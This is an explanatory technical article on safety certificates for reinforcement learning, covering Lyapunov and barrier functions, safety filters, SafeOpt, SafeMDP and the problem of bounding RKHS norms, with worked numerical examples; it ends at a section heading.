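# Safety certificates for reinforcement learning in low-dimensional state spaces, and why they do not directly extend to images

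## What is a safety certificate, and what does it promise a learning agent?

A safety certificate is a mathematical function that proves a controlled system will stay within safe limits. It takes the system's state, the numbers that together with the next action determine what the system does next, and returns a single number. For a pendulum on a motor, the state is the angle and the angular speed. If the certificate's output changes in the right way over one time step, from every state in some region, the system can never leave that region, and if the region contains no failures, the system never fails. The theory is more than a century old. Between roughly 2002 and 2021, researchers applied it to reinforcement learning and built algorithms that provably stay safe while learning, mostly for systems described by a handful of numbers. Their proofs assume that the state is known, so they do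 not directly extend to an agent that receives camera images instead.

Reinforcement learning is a way of finding a good control rule by trial and error. At each time step, an agent (the learning program) takes an action, the system moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, and it learns by adjusting this policy to increase its total reward over time. The agent usually starts without a model of the system, so it has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Otherwise, it would never discover better ones. In their review of the field, *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) note that these exploratory actions may be unsafe.

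A learning agent's bad action can destroy physical hardware, whereas in a computer game it only loses a round. In *Models Matter*, Voigt and Haddadin (2026) describe two years of training robot arms on 22 tasks that involved pushing plugs, keys and connectors into tight sockets. Standard learning algorithms with the least built-in physics succeeded 5.7% of the time on average and repeatedly destroyed the parts they were handling. A method with a detailed model of contact and force succeeded on all 22 tasks. Tight insertion is unforgiving because a small error in position produces a large force, but the problem is general and old. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) pointed out that exploratory actions can degrade control even after an agent has begun to perform well.

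What the agent can do about this depends on what it can measure. Its observation, the data from its sensors, may not reveal the whole state. For example, a single photograph of a pendulum shows the angle but not the speed. Two pendulums that look identical in the photograph may be swinging in opposite directions, and the torque that steadies one pushes the other further off balance. The standard formalism for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a system with a true state, about which the agent receives only partial information, so that the best policy depends on the whole history of observations and actions. Most work on certificates avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent observes the state directly.

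### States that are doomed before they fail

The failure set contains the states that violate the constraint, such as a collision, a fall or a joint bent too far. A state outside the failure set may still be unsafe. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

A system with one state variable shows the same thing in numbers. Let the state be x, and let the next state be

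x' = 1.2x + u,

where the agent chooses u anywhere between −1 and 1. The system fails when |x| exceeds 8. Left alone, it drifts away from zero by 20% a step, and the action can push back by at most 1.

From x = 5, full braking (u = −1) gives 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, so the agent can hold the system there indefinitely. From x = 6, full braking gives 6.2, then 6.44, 6.73, 7.07, 7.49, 7.99 and 8.58. The system fails on the seventh step, and no other actions could have prevented the failure. Under full braking, the distance beyond 5 grows by a factor of 1.2 every step, so any start above 5 ends in failure.

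A safe set is a set of states from which some available policy avoids the failure set forever. The largest one here runs from −5 to 5, while the non-failure states run from −8 to 8. Smaller safe sets include the interval from −1 to 1 and the single state 0, since the agent can hold the system in either. Hsu and colleagues remark that finding some safe set is seldom hard, since a robot that never moves will not collide with anything in a static environment. Finding one large enough for the robot to do its job is harder.

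### One step in place of infinitely many

A designer can test a state by simulating a fixed number of steps and looking for a failure, but however many steps are simulated, some states close enough to x = 5 will pass even though failure is inevitable. From x = 5.01, full braking delays the failure until the 32nd step, and from x = 5.0001, until the 57th.

Certificates get around this with forward invariance. A set is forward invariant under a given policy if the system, once inside, never leaves. To prove this, it is enough to show that one step from any state in the set lands in the set again, because every later step then also starts inside the set.

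For the braking example, a suitable certificate is h(x) = 5 − |x|, which is non-negative exactly on the safe set. Inside this set, the policy u = −x/5 stays within the braking limit and gives x' = 1.2x − 0.2x = x, so h stays constant and never becomes negative. This calculation covers every state in the set and every future time step. The same check fails for a set that is too large, such as the one from −6 to 6. At x = 6, even maximum braking takes the agent to 6.2, which is outside the set. The check finds this failure immediately, while the simulation took seven steps to show it.

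The condition must hold at every one of the infinitely many states in the region, and few real systems are simple enough to prove this with a line of algebra. One approach is to check a fine grid of states and use a bound on how fast the functions can change to cover the states in between. Another is to train a neural network as the certificate, penalising it wherever the condition fails in a large random sample of states. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, warn that finding no violations at the training points gives only statistical evidence that the certificate is valid. Proving that the condition holds throughout the region requires a further verification step.

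Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and reachability values all turn a question about the whole future into one about the next step, but they differ in what they require of that step. A Lyapunov function must fall at every step as the system moves towards a goal state, which shows that the system returns there. A barrier function is non-negative on the safe set and may not fall too fast near the set's edge. A reachability value is the worst safety margin the system will meet even if the agent acts as safely as possible from now on.

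### Filters and backup policies

A safety filter makes a certificate useful to a learning agent. The filter sits between the agent and the machine, checks each action the agent proposes, and replaces or corrects any that would take the system out of the safe set. It relies on a backup policy known to keep the system safe starting from any state in the set.

Suppose the braking system is at x = 4 and the exploring agent proposes u = 1, which would move the system to 5.8. A filter that checked only for failure would allow this action because 5.8 is well short of 8, but the system would then fail eight steps later even with the brakes fully on. A filter with the certificate computes h(5.8) = −0.8 and intervenes. It can trim the action to u = 0.2, the largest value that keeps the next state within 5, or switch to the backup policy, which here applies u = −0.8 and holds the system at 4. Between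 about −3.33 and 3.33, no permitted action can take the system out of the safe set in one step, so the filter never intervenes.

Hsu and colleagues show that a wide range of filters rest on the same argument. The system starts in a state from which the backup policy works, and the filter passes only those actions after which the backup policy would still work. The backup is therefore always available, even if the filter never has to use it. This argument does not depend on how the agent picks its actions. Perkins and Barto made the same point in 2002 about their own construction, which limits the agent to actions checked in advance against a Lyapunov function. Their guarantee holds whether the agent is learning, acting at random or running a finished policy. One group can therefore design the filter without knowing the task, while another trains the agent without considering safety.

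The guarantee limits the agent's freedom to explore. With the small safe set from −1 to 1, the filter would be just as sound, but the agent would never find out what happens at x = 3. The filter also depends on the system's state, and the arithmetic above assumed that x was known. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in physical machines, lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the requirements of a working filter.

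It also assumed that the factor 1.2 was known, which a learning agent typically does not know. If the designer knows only that the factor is at most 1.25, the agent must plan for 1.25, and the largest set it can certify shrinks to |x| ≤ 4. If measurements taken inside that set lower the upper bound to 1.21, the certified set grows to about |x| ≤ 4.76. The basic pattern of safe learning is to collect data where safety is already proven and use it to prove safety for a larger set.

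For systems with more complicated unknowns, researchers often use a Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model of an unknown function that returns a prediction and an uncertainty at every input. The uncertainty is small near past measurements and larger far from them. A cautious algorithm treats every value within a suitable multiple of the uncertainty of the prediction as possible and certifies safety against the worst one. The algorithm also needs a safe place to start, so Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, assume an initial policy that is already safe in some small region. They also state that this kind of safe learning is impossible in general without assumptions about the system. If the dynamics could jump abruptly, for example, measurements at one state would give no information about nearby states.

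### Grades of guarantee

The word "safe" covers promises of very different strength. Brunke and colleagues rank three levels: constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the method merely encourages. A comparison with image-based methods needs a finer scale, from strongest to weakest:

- Certain. The system never enters the failure set, whatever disturbance occurs within stated bounds. If an unknown push of up to 0.1 disturbs the braking system at every step, the certain safe set shrinks from |x| ≤ 5 to |x| ≤ 4.5. Noise without an upper bound can rule this grade out altogether. Perkins and Barto also studied a pendulum under Gaussian noise, and no controller could keep it near upright indefinitely.
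- With probability 1 − δ over the whole run. One small number δ covers every step of training together. In the work of Berkenkamp and colleagues it is the chance that the error bounds of the statistical model are wrong somewhere. If the bounds are right everywhere, no step fails. A promise about each step separately is much weaker: at 99.9% safety per step, with independent steps, a run of 1,000 steps stays free of failure only about 37% of the time.
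- On average over episodes. This is the promise of the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises reward while the expected total of a separate cost stays below a threshold. If a crash costs 1 and the threshold is 0.1, a policy that crashes once in every twenty episodes satisfies the constraint.
- Statistical, on held-out data. Tests on examples kept aside from training bound the chance of an error on a new example. Hsu and colleagues stress the condition: the test cases and the conditions of use must come from the same distribution. A learning agent strains that condition by its nature, because every change of policy changes which states it visits.
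- A measured violation rate. Somebody ran the system and counted. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a robot arm to insert a USB plug while a learned risk estimate decided when a recovery policy should take over. Across this task and two simulated ones, they report 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than with earlier recovery-based learning. They state plainly that their method gives no formal guarantee of zero violations.

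Brunke and colleagues put the average constraint in their lowest level, together with simple penalties for bad behaviour. The constraint belongs well below the 1 − δ grade because it allows individual disasters as long as they are rare enough. It may also apply only to the finished policy, and Hogewind and colleagues observe that the agent can cause harm in every interaction before it reaches a safe policy.

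The ranking compares the form of the promises, but each promise also depends on its assumptions. If the true factor in the braking example were 1.3, the largest set the agent could stay within would be |x| ≤ 3.33, and the "certain" certificate for |x| ≤ 5 would be false. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat every guarantee as a statement about a defined set of operating conditions. A certificate proves nothing outside those conditions, whereas a violation rate from many trials on the real machine gives some evidence of how that machine behaves.

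### The systems of the early work

The certificates of 2002 to 2021 mostly reached the two upper grades, but on small systems. Perkins and Barto tested their method on four simulated control problems, the first a pendulum fully described by its angle and angular velocity. Fifteen years later, Berkenkamp and colleagues demonstrated theirs on a simulated inverted pendulum, which never fell over while learning. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac and Akametalu let a real quadrotor learn to fly behind a reachability-based filter. It never crashed, although the safety analysis treated the vehicle as a single moving point, which kept the number of state variables low. According to Hsu and colleagues, the standard grid computation of reachability values cannot handle more than about six.

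These studies also had access to the state. Brunke and colleagues explicitly assume throughout their review that state measurements are available, possibly with noise, and they leave out perception. Two years later, Hsu and colleagues still listed reconciling rigorous guarantees with high-dimensional sensor input as an open problem.

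## How can an agent enlarge a set of choices it already knows to be safe?

In the braking example, only one number was unknown, and measurements inside the certified interval were enough to widen it. When a whole function is unknown, the agent needs a rule for what a measurement at one point proves about the points around it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) supplied such a rule with the SafeOpt algorithm, and a family of later algorithms builds on it.

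SafeOpt does not model movement between states. The agent has a finite list of settings, such as pairs of controller gains, and trying a setting returns a noisy score. A setting x is safe if its true score f(x) reaches a fixed threshold. The agent must find a high-scoring setting without ever trying an unsafe one. It keeps a growing set of settings it has proved safe, called the certified set below.

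### One round of SafeOpt

The agent starts from a seed, meaning one or more settings already known to be safe. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, the most the score can change per unit of distance between settings. A GP supplies a lower and an upper bound on the true score of every setting. Each round has four steps:

1. Certify new settings. A setting x′ joins the certified set if some certified x has a lower bound that stays at or above the threshold after subtracting L times the distance from x to x′.
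2. Find the expanders. These are certified settings whose upper bound, put through the same subtraction, would certify at least one new setting. A good result there could enlarge the set.
3. Find the likely maximisers, the certified settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set.
4. Among the expanders and likely maximisers, try the setting with the widest gap between its bounds, and update the GP with the result.

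Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 2, and the lower and upper bounds on the score at a certified setting x are 0.6 and 1.2. The score can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it is at least 0 everywhere within 0.6/2 = 0.3 of x, and all settings in that range join the certified set. If the true score at x were 1.2, every setting within 0.6 would be certified, so x is an expander as long as the list contains settings between 0.3 and 0.6 away. The agent tries x again, and the bounds tighten to 0.8 and 1.0. The certified radius grows to 0.4, but more trials at x can never increase it beyond 0.5, because the score there is at most 1.0. To expand the set further, the agent has to try settings near the new edge. If one of them has a lower bound of 0.3, everything within 0.15 of it is certified. If its score is close to 0, expansion in that direction stops.

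Each step certifies every setting within its radius, so the certified set cannot cross a band of unsafe settings, no matter how good the settings on the other side are. Sui and colleagues therefore compare their algorithm with the best setting safely reachable from the seed rather than the best setting overall.

The expanders keep the search from getting stuck at a local optimum. Sui and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that always picks the certified setting with the highest upper bound. On random test functions, this rule sometimes got stuck because it neglected low-scoring settings at the edge of the certified set, where a trial would have enlarged the set. They also ran the algorithms on recordings of how muscles in rats with spinal cord injuries responded to 126 electrode configurations. A standard GP optimiser with no safety rule soon chose configurations below the threshold, while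 SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

### How wide the bounds must be

A GP starts from a kernel k(x, x′), a function that describes how strongly the scores at two settings are related. After some trials with scores y, its prediction μ and its uncertainty σ at any setting x are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

Here k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each tried setting, K is the table of kernel values among the tried settings, λ is the assumed noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the observed scores. The formula for σ does not include the scores, so the uncertainty depends only on where the agent has measured.

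Suppose a common bell-shaped kernel equals 1 at distance zero and 0.61 at one length-scale, λ is 0.01, and a single trial returns a score of 1. The GP then predicts 0.99 with σ = 0.10 at the tried setting and 0.60 with σ = 0.80 one length-scale away. Three length-scales away, the prediction is back to roughly 0 with σ = 1.

To turn σ into a guarantee, the agent needs a multiplier β such that

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x)

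for every setting and every round at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The choice of β matters a great deal. In the one-trial example, the lower bound μ − βσ with β = 2 stays above 0 out to almost half a length-scale. With β = 10 it is about 0 even at the setting just tried, and the agent has to repeat the trial before it can certify anything nearby.

The most widely used valid formula in analyses of these algorithms is a 2017 result by Chowdhury and Gopalan:

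β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))).

It holds when λ is at least 1; for smaller λ, R/√λ replaces R. Its three quantities are as follows.

B is an upper bound on the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions that can be built from the kernel. This norm measures how complex f is relative to the kernel. A sum of kernel bumps centred at points xᵢ with weights αᵢ has a squared norm equal to the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs. Sharper changes require a larger norm. With the bell-shaped kernel, a function that goes from 1 to −1 over three length-scales can have a norm as low as 1.4, but one that does so within a tenth of a length-scale has a norm of at least 20. A GP fitted to a few points could miss such a drop entirely, but B rules out any drop so sharp that the norm of f would exceed B.

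R describes the noise: large errors must be no more likely than under Gaussian noise with standard deviation R.

The information gain γ is the most information about f that the agent could have obtained from the number of trials it has run so far. With prior and noise variances of 1, twenty trials at the same setting yield 1.5 units of information, while one trial at each of twenty unrelated settings yields 6.9 in total. Smooth kernels keep γ small because they relate many settings to one another, but γ still grows with the number of inputs.

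With B = 10, R = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives β ≈ 14.6. Sui and colleagues used an older bound with much larger constants. With the same function norm and γ, it gives an interval of roughly 800 standard deviations on either side of the prediction after 20 trials.

Given this bound, two guarantees provably hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every setting the agent tries is safe, and after a finite number of trials, the score of its best guess is within a chosen accuracy ε of the best safely reachable score. The required number of trials rises with the size of the reachable set and at least as fast as 1/ε². This is the second-highest grade of guarantee, a probability over the whole run, and it depends on a safe seed and on correct values for L, B and the noise bound.

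### Tuning a real quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applied the method to a small commercial quadrotor. The quadrotor had to move one metre sideways, and the agent tuned the two gains of the controller responsible for that motion. Each five-second trial produced a score based on tracking error and control effort. The threshold allowed scores somewhat worse than that of the initial controller, which was poor but stable, because otherwise no neighbouring setting could have qualified.

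The list of 10,000 gain pairs deliberately included some that were certain to crash the quadrotor. In 30 trials the agent found a fast, smooth controller and never tried a pair below the threshold. An ordinary GP optimiser would have started with the pair whose prediction was most uncertain, and that pair makes the quadrotor unstable.

This result does not test the theorem, because Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant, certified settings directly from the GP's lower bound, and fixed β at 2. Their evidence is a measured violation rate, which is the lowest grade. Even if the trials had been independent, 30 trials without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% per trial.

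A single score is also a crude definition of safety, because a controller with high gains can track well on average and still overshoot or exceed the motors' limits. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to several safety functions, each separate from the score, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during a trial. They note that the system being tuned may contain computer vision, because the method uses only settings and measured outcomes, never the state. Because the method evaluates whole trials, it cannot intervene partway through one, as a safety filter can.

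### When a choice changes where the agent is

A quadrotor can return to its starting point between trials, so it can try any certified setting next. A rover exploring unknown ground has to drive to each new place and may not be able to drive back. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) defined safety for such problems as the ability to return. They showed that finding the best exploration policy among all those that guarantee the agent can get back is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so they searched a subset of these policies efficiently instead.

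Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined this idea with SafeOpt in an algorithm called SafeMDP. The agent knows where each action leads but does not know which states are safe. A GP models an unknown safety value for each state, and the agent may enter a new state only if three conditions hold:

- The Lipschitz rule certifies the state's safety value, as in SafeOpt.
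- One action leads there from the set of states the agent can already visit and leave.
- Some path leads from there back to that set and passes only through certified states.

Among the permitted states that could expand the set, the agent picks the most uncertain one and takes the shortest certified path to it. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything safely reachable, up to the accuracy ε. The return condition keeps the agent out of states that are safe in themselves but have no safe way out, such as the flat floor of a crater that a rover cannot climb out of.

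SafeMDP was tested in simulation on real elevation data from Mars, covering an area of 120 by 70 metres in one-metre squares. The real rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but the algorithm used a cautious limit of 25°, or about 0.47 metres of climb per one-metre step. The limit applied only uphill, so the rover could descend a 0.6-metre step that it could not climb back up. The map contained a crater with walls of this kind.

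In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. Without the return condition, the rover quickly got stuck. With the return condition but no slope constraint, it drove over the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. Random exploration also ended in an unsafe attempt. A version without expanders stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area. As with the quadrotor, β was 2, which aims for safety in each round rather than over the whole run. The researchers also had to tune the GP's parameters to get both safety and good coverage. The theorem assumes that every action has a known, certain result. The Lyapunov methods in the next section drop that assumption and use the GP to model the dynamics.

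### The unknown norm

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that the guarantee had never applied in practice. As far as they could establish, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the valid β with a convenient constant, usually 2 and sometimes 3 or 4. They infer that even the original experiments did so. At any one point, a Gaussian variable falls within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time, but the proof needs the bounds to hold at all points and in all rounds.

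They generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of exactly 10 and drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements for each. With β = 2, the true function went outside the GP's bounds at one or more points in 27% of these sets on average, though the rate varied widely between functions. They then ran 10,000 complete searches per function, each with 20 trials. The table compares SafeOpt with β = 2, SafeOpt with a valid formula for β and different values of B, and their own algorithm, LoSBO. Final performance is the score of the agent's best guess, scaled so that the threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

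| Method | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

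The column for the worst function matters most because the theorem promises at most a δ chance of failure for each fixed function, and δ was 1% here. With B = 2.5, the average stays under 1%, but a system that resembles the worst function has a 13% chance of an unsafe trial. With the correct B there were no violations, which is consistent with the theorem. But nearly a third of those runs never got started, and doubling B raised that share to two thirds, so a designer cannot simply choose a huge B to be safe.

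The designer also cannot work out the correct B. Fiedler and colleagues review the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm and find none that a designer could use to turn ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. Several describe the norm through the function's values at finitely many points, but these generally give lower bounds, and safety needs an upper bound. They also require exact values of the function the agent is trying to learn. The designer cannot test different values of B on the machine either, because every trial has to be safe, including the first.

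Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO) certifies safety without the GP. It assumes a Lipschitz constant L and a hard limit E on the size of the measurement error. If a trial at x returns a score y, the true score at x is at least y − E, and the true score at x′ is at least y − E − L·d(x, x′), where d is the distance between them. LoSBO certifies x′ whenever this lower bound reaches the threshold. With a measured score of 0.7, E = 0.1 and L = 2, the certified radius is again 0.3. The GP is used only to choose which certified setting to try next, so a bad β can lead to wasted trials but not unsafe ones.

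If L and E are right, the guarantee is certain, not just probable. However, LoSBO gives up the proof that the agent will find the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly in some cases, though they found none in their experiments. They computed L from the true functions and added 10%, so the zeros in LoSBO's row show what happens when the assumption holds, not how often a designer would choose a correct L.

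### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm and tries to learn it during the search. It starts from the norm of the GP's prediction, which is easy to compute with the formula above. This norm approaches the true norm from below as trials accumulate, so using it directly would be too optimistic. The algorithm therefore generates thousands of random functions that fit the measurements so far, averages their norms, and adds a statistical margin. In an example with a true norm of 1, the resulting bound was 5.71 after 5 samples, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

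The bound holds with a chosen probability if the true norm is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions for which this condition fails, especially when the norm is very large and there are few measurements. They tuned two gains of a real rotary pendulum in 15 trials without a failure, but left a proof of safety for the whole algorithm to later work.

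*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) provided that proof. The new version sorts 1,000 random functions by norm, discards some of those with the largest norms, and uses the largest remaining norm as B. The error rates the designer accepts determine how many functions are discarded, which is nearly 80 with the paper's settings. B also replaces the Lipschitz constant, because a function's norm limits how fast it can change. In a check on 200 synthetic functions, the estimate fell below the true norm twice.

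The resulting guarantee is weaker. With the error rates used in the experiments, the theorem gives 99% confidence that the whole run is safe with a probability of about 89%. It also assumes that the norms of the true function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution, although the true function is determined by the physical system and not drawn from the designer's generator. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function. The designer no longer guesses B but still chooses how to generate the random functions, and that choice matters most in the first few trials, when there is little data to correct it. In six simulated control tasks, the method improved policies without a safety violation, while SafeOpt often failed with a low guess for B and mostly explored too little or stopped early with a high guess.

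Both papers also argue that Lipschitz constants and noise limits are usually unknown too, and that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as an RKHS norm. This is a fair point, but a Lipschitz constant is easier to judge because it has units, such as points of score per unit of gain, so an engineer can argue about whether a given value is plausible. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and leave practitioners to judge case by case whether the result can be trusted. The original SafeOpt guarantee also needed a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise, so LoSBO drops the assumption about B without adding a new one.

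Controller tuning is a hard case for either assumption, because performance can collapse at the edge of stability. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a at every step. The state settles down at a = 0.9999 but grows exponentially at a = 1.0001. They therefore estimate the norm separately in small regions around the trials, away from such abrupt changes. A single Lipschitz constant must also hold where performance collapses. If that raises L from 2 to 200, a lower bound of 0.6 certifies a radius of only 0.003 instead of 0.3. The agent cannot find a better value of L by experiment, since the trials needed for that would already have to be safe.

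## How does a Lyapunov function keep a learning agent within reach of recovery?

SafeOpt evaluates a controller by its score over a whole trial, and SafeMDP requires the result of each action to be known in advance. A Lyapunov function applies at each time step within a trial and can still give a guarantee when the next state is somewhat uncertain. It guarantees both that the system stays within limits and that it returns to a chosen goal state. An agent that explores inside the proven region can therefore always recover.

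Let f(x, u) be the next state when the agent takes action u in state x, and let the goal be the state 0. A Lyapunov function v(x) is a continuous function that equals 0 at the goal and is positive everywhere else. Its level set V(c) contains all states with v(x) ≤ c. The decrease condition for a policy π is

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

for every state in V(c) except the goal. If this holds, V(c) is a region of attraction, meaning that the system stays in V(c) from any starting point there and converges to the goal.

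The first half of this claim is forward invariance again, because the next state has v below c and so is also in the set. For the second half, v falls at every step but cannot go below 0, so it must approach a limit. Suppose that limit were 0.3. The system would then remain forever among states with v between 0.3 and c. If the functions are continuous and the level set is bounded, the fall per step has a smallest value over those states, say 0.001. Enough such falls would total more than c, which is impossible. The limit must therefore be 0, and v is 0 only at the goal.

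The braking system, x' = 1.2x + u with u between −1 and 1, shows the difference between staying safe and recovering. The earlier policy u = −x/5 keeps the system safe by holding it where it is, so v(x) = |x| never falls. The policy u = −1.2x, cut off at −1 and 1, brings the system to 0 in one step from anywhere within 0.83 of the goal. From further out, it gives |x'| = 1.2|x| − 1, which is less than |x| whenever |x| is below 5, so every level set with c below 5 is a region of attraction. From x = 4.9, the system needs 22 steps to reach 0.

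### Controllers that all descend

Perkins and Barto applied this idea by restricting the agent to ready-made controllers, each designed to lower a Lyapunov function L. The agent learns when to switch between them. They prove that if every available choice either reaches a target set or lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ, the system reaches the target within L/Δ steps, rounded up, where L is its starting value. If L starts at 2 and Δ is 0.1, the system takes at most 20 steps, whichever controllers the agent chooses.

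In their first test, a simulated pendulum hangs straight down, and its motor is too weak to lift it directly. The agent has to swing it back and forth until it has enough energy to reach the top. With the angle θ measured from upright and suitable units, the pendulum's energy is

E = 1 + cos θ + ½ (angular speed)².

The pendulum's energy E is 0 when it hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright at rest, so L = 2 − E measures the missing energy. Energy changes at a rate equal to torque times angular velocity, so a torque in the direction of motion adds energy. Perkins and Barto used this principle to write two controllers, one at full strength and one at half, with a correction that keeps the pendulum from stalling where torque and gravity balance. The agent picks one of them every second. When the energy reaches 2, the motor switches off and the pendulum coasts to the top.

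They compared this agent with three less restricted agents in 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials each. A test trial without exploration followed each learning trial.

| What the agent could choose | First 10 test trials that reached the goal | Longest test trial | Average time, last 1,000 test trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two energy-raising controllers | 100% | 35.2 s | 21.0 s |
| Those two, or constant torque either way | 96.0% | stopped at 900 s | 19.8 s |
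| Constant torque either way | 82.4% | stopped at 900 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torque or a balancing controller, with no automatic coasting | 50.4% | stopped at 900 s | 18.7 s |

The second agent had the same two safe controllers as the first but was not required to use them, and some of its test trials never reached the goal.

The restriction also left the safest agent about 12% slower than the least restricted one after long training. The faster agents learned to push against the motion near the end of each swing, which turns the pendulum round sooner and leaves more time at high speed, where the motor adds energy fastest. Pushing against the motion briefly lowers the pendulum's energy, which the safest agent was not allowed to do. The trade-off was sharper for a simulated three-joint arm with six state variables. The unrestricted agent had a lower average cost at the end of training (284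 against 320), but its worst test trial had a cost of 244,510, compared with 2,412 for the restricted agent.

Random disturbances weaken the guarantee. Perkins and Barto prove that if each step lowers L only with some probability, and L has an upper limit, the system eventually reaches the target with probability 1. Their bound on how long this takes can be very loose, because it is based only on unbroken runs of descents. If the target is 20 descents away and each step has a 50% chance of descending, the bound guarantees only about a one-in-a-million chance of arriving in any block of 20 steps.

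A bigger limitation is that the designer must supply the Lyapunov function and know the dynamics. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that an agent with known dynamics could learn in simulation, where failures are harmless. Learning on the real machine is most useful when the model is wrong, and their proofs do not cover that case.

### Bounding the next step with a learned model

A safety certificate computed from a wrong model can include unsafe states. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems with Gaussian Processes*, simulated an upright pendulum whose motor could not recover from a lean of more than 30°. Their prior model left out friction and assumed a mass of 0.10 kg instead of the true 0.15 kg. The region of attraction computed from this model included states from which the true pendulum would fall. The researchers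 kept the controller fixed and used a Gaussian process to learn the model's error, starting from a small region known to be safe (within 5° of upright and at most 10° per second). After 100 measurements, the learned region lay inside the true one.

The 2017 algorithm by Berkenkamp and colleagues also improves the policy while it learns. This is harder because each policy has its own region of attraction, and a change that improves performance can shrink it. The algorithm splits the dynamics into two parts,

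f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u),

where h is a known model, perhaps from textbook physics, and g is its unknown error. After n measurements, the GP gives a predicted next state μ and an uncertainty σ for every pair of state and action. As in SafeOpt, a valid multiplier β keeps the true next state within βσ of the prediction everywhere.

The decrease condition concerns v at the next state, so the algorithm converts one uncertainty into the other. If L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v, the next Lyapunov value lies in the interval

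v(μ) ± L_v β σ.

Let uₙ(x) be the upper end of this interval when the agent takes the policy's action in state x. If uₙ(x) is below v(x), then v falls at x even in the worst case the model allows.

To cover every state in the region, the algorithm checks a grid on which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point, and requires a stricter condition at the grid points:

uₙ(x) < v(x) − L_Δv τ, with L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

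Here L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. The margin covers everything that can change between a grid point and a state up to τ away:

- The current value v(x) can differ by up to L_v τ.
- The policy's action can differ by up to L_π τ, so state and action together differ by up to (L_π + 1)τ.
- The next state can then differ by up to L_f (L_π + 1)τ, and its Lyapunov value by up to L_v L_f (L_π + 1)τ.

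With L_v = 2, L_f = 1.5 and L_π = 3, the constant is L_Δv = 2 × 1.5 × 4 + 2 = 14. A grid with τ = 0.01 then needs a margin of 0.14, so at a grid point with v(x) = 1, the upper bound must be below 0.86. If the predicted next value is 0.80 and βσ is 0.02, the upper bound is 0.80 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.84 and the point passes. If βσ is 0.04, the upper bound is 0.88 and the point fails, even though v probably decreases there. More data near that point could change the result.

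The designer can reduce the margin with a finer grid, which has more points to check, or with a smoother policy. Lowering L_π from 3 to 1 cuts the margin to 0.08. However fine the grid, the check cannot pass where v(x) is smaller than the margin, because v is never negative. Close to the goal, the proof therefore relies on the initial policy, which the designer must already know to be safe there.

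### Improving the policy and choosing experiments

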